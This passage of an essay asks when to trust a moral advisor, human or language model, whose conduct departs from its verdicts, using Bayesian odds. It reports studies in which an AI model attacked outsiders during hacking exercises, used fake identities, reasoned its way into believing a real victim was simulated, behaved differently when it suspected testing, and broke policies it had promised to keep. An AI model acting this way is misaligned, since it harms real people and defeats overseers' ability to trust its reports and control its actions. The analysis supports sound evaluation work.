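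Those scenarios also show that good conduct can reveal little about the reasons behind it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. But the main reason GPT-5.5 gave for holding back was that an attack would be difficult, while Opus 5 mainly said that it would be harmful or outside the task. An observer who saw only the attacks would rate GPT-5.5 slightly above Opus 5.

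### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Their training may have closed the gap, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs in the larger set of scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues think suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replays, so they can't say how it would act if it thought nobody was checking.

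A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also affect its verdicts. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the larger evaluation was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. A direct question may itself make a model think of being tested. But when Reblitz-Richardson told the small OLMo model that the prompts came from an internal safety evaluation, the gap without any incentive shrank by only about 0.01.

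A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attacked in 32 percent. It is hard to know what it would have done to a person it believed was real, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI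 can't rule out that those models knew they were being tested.

Both may be right. Anthropic knows much more about how it trained the models, but it also has an interest in the more flattering explanation. Until someone can observe the newer models when they don't suspect a test, the lack of a gap in Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that it acts on its verdicts.

### Gap size and accuracy

A model with a large gap between its verdicts and its conduct might also give wrong verdicts more often, and the director would then have a reason to avoid it as an advisor. The studies above mostly compare a model's conduct with its own verdicts or stated values, and that comparison can't show whether the verdicts were correct.

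The replays suggest that the size of the gap between a model's answers and its conduct is a poor measure of how accurate the answers are. With too few clarifications, Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated, and it attacked. That answer was false but consistent with the attack. As the clarifications accumulated, its answers became more accurate while its conduct stayed the same, so the gap widened. A measure of judgment based on the gap would therefore have scored the more accurate answers lower.

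In a smaller example, OLMo broke the norm in 22 of 208 scenarios and also judged that breaking it was right. These cases don't count as gaps between judgment and conduct, although they include some of its worst verdicts. They correspond to Aristotle's vicious person, who believes that the wrong he does is right.

Some evidence points the other way. Among all the models in the replays, Mythos 5 attacked most consistently, and it and Opus 4.6 most often gave false answers about the situation. So bad conduct and bad answers may go together across models, even if the size of the gap between them reveals little. But one model is too few to establish a pattern, and these answers concerned a single incident.

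A proper test could start with Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, which already have outside ratings of the right option. A researcher could record how often each of many models judges that option to be right, and check whether models with larger gaps between judgment and conduct do so less often. Clear cases would be important because the ratings come from other language models and might contain the same mistakes as the judgments being tested.

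### Verdicts in the middle of a task

The most worrying result for an advisor is that its verdict may depend on when it is asked. In 25 replays with all 16 clarifications in place, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the exercise.

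New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, review what Mythos 5 had learned during each replay. In 18 of the 25 replays, Opus 5 found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. In six it found no evidence either way, and in one it found evidence for a connection. Opus 5 isn't a perfect judge, but it would have to be badly wrong for the evidence to justify the drift.

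Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its answers, including 15 kinds of argument that Järviniemi and colleagues considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It sometimes argued that the surroundings must be artificial because the dates were in 2026, which was the actual year. Every invalid argument they found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

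One of these arguments starts from a sound moral principle. Mythos 5 reasoned that responsible people would never design an exercise that involved attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The principle should have stopped the attack, but the model used it to reach a false belief that permitted the attack. Testing its grasp of moral principles wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the distortion was in its account of the facts.

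The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training causes it. A model rewarded for completing tasks may come to favor reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know the details of Anthropic's training, and all their scenarios involve hacking exercises. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

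Mythos 5 might instead have been lying when it answered. An early look at its written reasoning found similar bad inferences, which suggests that it reached its false conclusions while working rather than inventing them for the questioner. Written reasoning can be a poor record of what produces a model's behavior, so lying remains possible, but the answer was unreliable either way.

Anthropic found a similar bias in other incidents, although the models' behavior in those was more excusable. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told in those tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A director who read the reasons for a verdict given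 halfway through a task could be misled in the same way.

Similarly, Holton argued that people who act against their moral judgments often revise those judgments to match their conduct. The experiments also show that a model's answers can drift within a single task, even though it still gives a better answer when asked the same question at the start.

The consequences depend on how the director uses the model. Suppose the firm has told the model to settle the burned-carpet claim as cheaply as possible, and the model has already exchanged several letters with the family. If he asks in the same conversation what the firm owes, the model may answer that the burn looks old or that the family must have moved the heater too close. He should open a new conversation, describe the case as something that happened to another firm, and leave out the instruction to save money. The model's earlier misleading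 notice gives him less reason to doubt that answer than one it gives while negotiating.

OLMo's changing verdicts show that a fresh conversation doesn't guarantee a good answer. The new conversation may also contain less information, since the one that produced the letters might have included a photograph or a repair bill. If the two answers differ, the director can ask which fact accounts for the difference and check it with someone outside the negotiation.

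## How much a gap should change the decision to defer

The director can treat the dispute as a question about evidence by asking whether an unreliable advisor is more likely than a reliable one to show a gap. If unreliable advisors are twice as likely as reliable ones to give an honest verdict and then write a misleading notice, the heater notice is a reason to trust the consultant's next verdict less. If reliable advisors do it just as often, he learns nothing about her accuracy from the notice, however badly it reflects on her.

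Bayes' rule, named after the clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how much the evidence should change his mind. The version in terms of odds is the easiest to use. Odds of 7 to 3 that an advisor is reliable are the same as a probability of 0.7. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if she is reliable ÷ its probability if she isn't)*

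People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the ratio. A colleague who never liked the consultant might start at 1 to 1 and the director at 7 to 3, but both could accept that the notice cuts their odds in half.

The probabilities in the examples below are invented. They show how the reasoning works, not how accurate any real advisor is.

### An advisor nobody has checked

Suppose that reliable advisors give the right verdict 90 percent of the time and unreliable ones 60 percent. The director thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the consultant is reliable, so he should expect her to be right 81 percent of the time (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). Then he reads the notice, which he thinks an unreliable advisor is twice as likely to produce as a reliable one. The odds that she is reliable fall from 7:3 to 7:6, which is a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54. Her expected accuracy falls to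 about 76 percent.

If the director gets such questions right 70 percent of the time on his own, he should still defer to her. The notice would have to be nearly five times as likely to come from an unreliable advisor as from a reliable one to lower her estimated accuracy to his. But if he gets them right 78 percent of the time, he should have deferred to her before the notice and should stop afterwards.

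The director would usually be wrong to compromise by following her advice less often than before. If he knows only that she is more accurate than he is, he replaces a better judgment with a worse one whenever he overrules her. This is Joseph Raz's argument for full deference, which Lackey discusses. Lackey also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time. Rats guess green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only about 62 percent of the time.

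Lackey replies that listeners often know something else. A listener who follows an expert except when he knows she is wrong does better than one who always follows her. The director can't know from the notice that she is wrong about the carpet, but he may have his own opinion. If he thinks the firm owes nothing and she says it must pay, and their mistakes are independent, the notice lowers the chance that she is right from 65 percent to about 58 percent. He should still side with her, but with so little confidence that a second opinion would be worth paying for.

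Many people react much more strongly to a gap. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, an online forum post, reports that when friends admit to not following their own advice, its credibility seems to drop by about 50 percent, though on reflection the drop rarely seems justified. One commenter objects that hypocrites are often trying to manipulate people or gain status, so a strong reaction protects us. This is a better reason to use a higher ratio for strangers with something to gain than to doubt a friend who admits the gap.

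Nobody has measured the ratio for moral advisors. A very rough guide is the correlation of 0.14 that Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. If gaps and unreliability were correlated that weakly, and each occurred in half of advisors, an unreliable advisor would be about 1.3 times as likely as a reliable one to have a gap. The consultant's expected accuracy would then fall only to 79 percent. But psychopathy isn't the same as having a gap, and an unusual judgment may be correct, so the true ratio could be quite different.

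### An advisor with a track record

Now suppose the director has checked 50 of the consultant's earlier verdicts and found 45 correct. Each correct verdict multiplies the odds that the consultant is reliable by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and each mistake divides them by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1). The whole record multiplies the odds by about 82,000, to roughly 191,000 to 1. The notice cuts them to about 96,000 to 1, but her expected accuracy is still 90 percent.

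The table shows her expected accuracy after the notice, in percent, for different records and different likelihood ratios.

| The notice is | No checked verdicts | 9 of 10 correct | 45 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally likely from both types | 81.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| twice as likely from an unreliable advisor | 76.2 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| five times as likely | 69.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
| ten times as likely | 65.7 | 80.7 | 90.0 |

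Even ten checked verdicts make a large difference. If nine are correct, the director should keep deferring to her even if the notice is ten times as likely with an unreliable advisor as with a reliable one.

The enormous odds in the last column depend on assuming only two types of advisor. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare several models of trust in a source and find that they differ subtly in their assumptions and behavior. But the conclusion here doesn't depend much on the model. If her accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely at first, then 45 correct verdicts out of 50 give an estimate of 88.5 percent. If a gap becomes steadily less likely as accuracy rises, and is still twice as likely at 60 percent as at 90, the notice lowers the estimate to 87.9 percent.

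In this example, the notice still halves the odds that she is reliable, but her track record makes those odds so high that halving them makes no practical difference. Eighteen independent gaps of the same strength, however, would make her more likely than not to be unreliable, despite her record. In practice, repeated gaps are rarely independent, because a single weakness for money could explain all of them.

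Evidence can also be screened off, meaning it has no force once one knows something else. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

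Similarly, the notice might count against the consultant only because it suggests that she doesn't understand why customers need to know about the fault. The director can test this by asking her about second-hand buyers and harmless faults. If he becomes certain that she does understand, neither the notice nor a hundred more like it would be a reason to doubt her. But if the notice also suggests that she says whatever pleases her clients, her understanding doesn't remove that worry.

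An advisor's reasons can also make her conduct irrelevant as evidence, if the director can assess them himself. But Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, points out that an argument can look sound to someone who doesn't know what it leaves out. An insincere or incompetent speaker may have picked only the convenient evidence, so a gap can be a reason to distrust her arguments as well as her word. The reason for warning customers is so simple that selective evidence is hardly a concern, but it is a serious one if her opinion about the carpet rests on past settlements that the director has never heard of.

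### A gap that concerns the verdict itself

The notice was about the thermostat, so it is relevant to the carpet only for what it suggests about the consultant's judgment in general. But suppose she tells the director that the firm must pay for the carpet, and he then learns that she refused to pay last year when a faulty iron from a shop she owns burned a customer's carpet. Perhaps she noticed some reason against paying that her verdict doesn't account for.

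The director starts out 81 percent confident in her verdict. Suppose the chance of her refusing was 0.2 if sellers owe such payments and 0.5 if they don't. Her refusal then lowers the odds that her verdict is right from 81:19 to about 32:19, or 63 percent. His own judgment is right 70 percent of the time, so if he thinks the firm owes nothing, he should now go with his own opinion. He shouldn't also lower the starting figure because the refusal makes her seem generally unreliable, since the 0.2 and 0.5 are meant to account for that already.

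If paying would have ruined her shop, she might well have refused whether or not she owed the money. The two probabilities would then be equal, so his confidence would stay at 81 percent. The same applies to the customer notice if the contract was tempting enough to produce it in either case. With a language model, the director can check this by removing the incentive, as Reblitz-Richardson did. If the model then acts on its verdict, its earlier conduct is poor evidence that the verdict is wrong.

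Aikin describes several other cases in which an apparent gap proves little. A small child complains that his father stays up later than he does, but adults need less sleep, so the father isn't breaking his own rule. A man who argues that God doesn't exist was once an altar boy, but he may have changed his mind. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong gives in once at a famous barbecue restaurant, which is weaker evidence of insincerity than eating there every week would be. Similarly, if the customer had left the iron face down on the carpet, the consultant's refusal would reveal almost nothing about what a firm owes when its thermostat sticks.

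A gap can even support a verdict. Aikin imagines a father who smokes but tells his son not to because smoking is addictive. If smoking is addictive, we would expect some people who know the danger to keep smoking, so the father's failure to stop is evidence that he is right. If we swap the two probabilities in the shop example, so that the probability of acting against the verdict is 0.5 if the verdict is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, confidence in the verdict rises from 81 to 91 percent.

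### What the rival views change

Smith's charge of practical irrationality affects these numbers only if judgment and motivation depend on a shared capacity. On Overton's theory, they do for fresh moral judgments, so the director could use a ratio close to 1 when the consultant is applying a familiar rule and a higher ratio when no rule settles the case.

Cholbi's condition on who counts as a moral expert doesn't change the ratio by itself. Aristotle's comparisons with the actor, the beginner and the drunk are more relevant, because each describes someone who is likely to have gaps and whose words may be a poor guide to the truth. The more common such people are among advisors with gaps, the higher the ratio should be.

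People who think that a gap weakens only an advisor's standing use a ratio of 1. Isserow and Klein would probably use a slightly higher one, since they allow that someone who doesn't take a cause seriously may be careless in judging it. Rini's suggestion that moral philosophers need to detach their thinking from their behavior could even bring the ratio below 1. If detachment made people better judges and also more likely to have gaps, a gap would be weak evidence that an advisor is reliable. If a gap were twice as likely from a reliable advisor as from an unreliable one, finding one would raise the consultant's expected accuracy from 81 to 85 percent.

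Bennett and Arpaly are concerned with the particular verdict. Conduct may sometimes respond to reasons that a person's explicit judgment misses, as Huck Finn's may have. If so, people are more likely to act against a mistaken verdict than a correct one. The fall to 63 percent depends on this assumption.

Two people who agreed on all of these probabilities would also agree on whether the director should defer, even if they disagreed about whether an unmoved person can make a sincere moral judgment.

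### What limits the calculation

The fifty checked verdicts largely determine the result in the second example, but the credentials problem makes them hard to obtain, since the director usually can't tell which answers are right. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) distinguish between using outcomes to update trust in a source and using one's own beliefs to do so. The second method provides much less information, though it is tempting when there are no outcomes to check.

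Suppose the director marks the consultant's fifty verdicts against his own opinions, which are right 70 percent of the time. If his mistakes are independent of the advisor's and each question has two possible answers, he will agree with a reliable advisor 66 percent of the time and with an unreliable one 54 percent of the time. If he agrees with the consultant on 33 of the fifty, the odds that she is reliable rise by a factor of about 4, rather than 82,000. If they share the same prejudices, even a factor of 4 is too high, and he will trust whoever thinks as he does.

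He can also examine her reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared lists by frontier models and by people of what a good analysis of a moral case should cover. The models captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations on the human lists. Such a comparison can show that an advisor overlooked the family's fear, for example, but it can't establish that the advisor gave each consideration the right weight. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* warns that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

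A track record is also a guide only to the kind of question and the conditions in which the advisor earned it. Perhaps the consultant had nothing to lose on forty of the fifty questions and got 39 right, while on the other ten an honest answer might have cost her money and she got six right. Her total is still 45 out of 50. But the carpet belongs with the ten, where she did no better than an unreliable advisor would. *Epistemic Deference to AI* lists four reasons to withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system:

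- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A gap isn't on the list, though one that exposed a bias in the system's verdicts would come under the second heading.

Some advisors may answer well only when they know somebody is checking. Suppose half of all unreliable advisors get 90 percent of test questions right but only 60 percent of real ones. Their test results would look like a reliable advisor's. A score of 45 out of 50 would then raise the consultant's expected accuracy to only 85 percent, and a gap twice as likely from an unreliable advisor as from a reliable one would lower it to 81 percent. A longer test wouldn't help, because both kinds of advisor would keep passing it.

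This is a practical problem with language models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

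But suspicion doesn't always spoil a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behavior. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, it will probably do so in real use too, so the test may still be representative. The director can reduce suspicion by mixing his test questions in with the firm's ordinary requests.

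Finally, asking one model several times gives the director less evidence than asking several independent advisors. If three independent advisors, each right 81 percent of the time, all say that the firm must pay, and the director has no prior leaning, he can be almost 99 percent confident. If he instead asks one such model three times and it makes the same mistakes every time, he should stay at 81 percent. For the same reason, fifty rewordings of one question can't replace fifty separate questions. A model's mistakes also do more harm than a consultant's because more firms share them. If a consultant is wrong about burned carpets, a few clients treat their customers unfairly, but thousands of firms may ask one model the same question in the same week.

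### Letting the advisor carry out the verdict

So far the director has only been deciding whether to believe the consultant. If he also lets her negotiate with the family, he needs to know whether she will do what she judges right when money is at stake, and the notice is direct evidence about that.

Suppose some advisors act on their verdicts 95 percent of the time under such pressure and others only half the time, and the director starts out 80 percent sure that the consultant is one of the dependable ones. He should expect her to act on her verdict 86 percent of the time. The less dependable advisors are ten times as likely to show a gap (50 percent against 5), so after the notice his estimate should fall to 63 percent. In the first example, the same notice lowered the expected accuracy of her verdicts by only five points. If her accuracy and her dependability are independent, the chance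 that she will reach the right verdict about the carpet and act on it falls from 70 percent to 48 percent.

Her fifty checked verdicts don't help here, because they don't show what she does when she has to act. Asking her whether she will behave properly doesn't help much either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents stated how committed they were to complying with a policy before they came under pressure to break it. A judge rated the commitment as strong or absolute in every run, yet the agents broke the policy in 3 to 6 percent of runs, depending on the model. The agents that broke the policy had made the same promise as those that kept it, so the promise didn't help predict which agents would break it. A more specific question about the policy might have revealed more, but the study didn't test one.

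Good verdicts don't guarantee good conduct either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models with high scores on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure. A firm that gave a model control of customer refunds because of its scores on such tests would be relying on the wrong evidence.

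The director can accept the consultant's verdict about the carpet and have someone else write to the family. If he has nobody else, he can read her letter before it goes out. He may not be able to tell whether her verdict is right, but he can see whether the letter offers the compensation it is supposed to offer. A person often asks a language model for both the verdict and the letter in one sitting, so it is easy to trust them equally. The risk is greatest when the model can send the letter itself and nobody reads it first.

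Huck Finn is the opposite case. Jim could trust Huck with his freedom, but anyone who asked Huck whether it was right to help a man escape slavery would have got the wrong answer.
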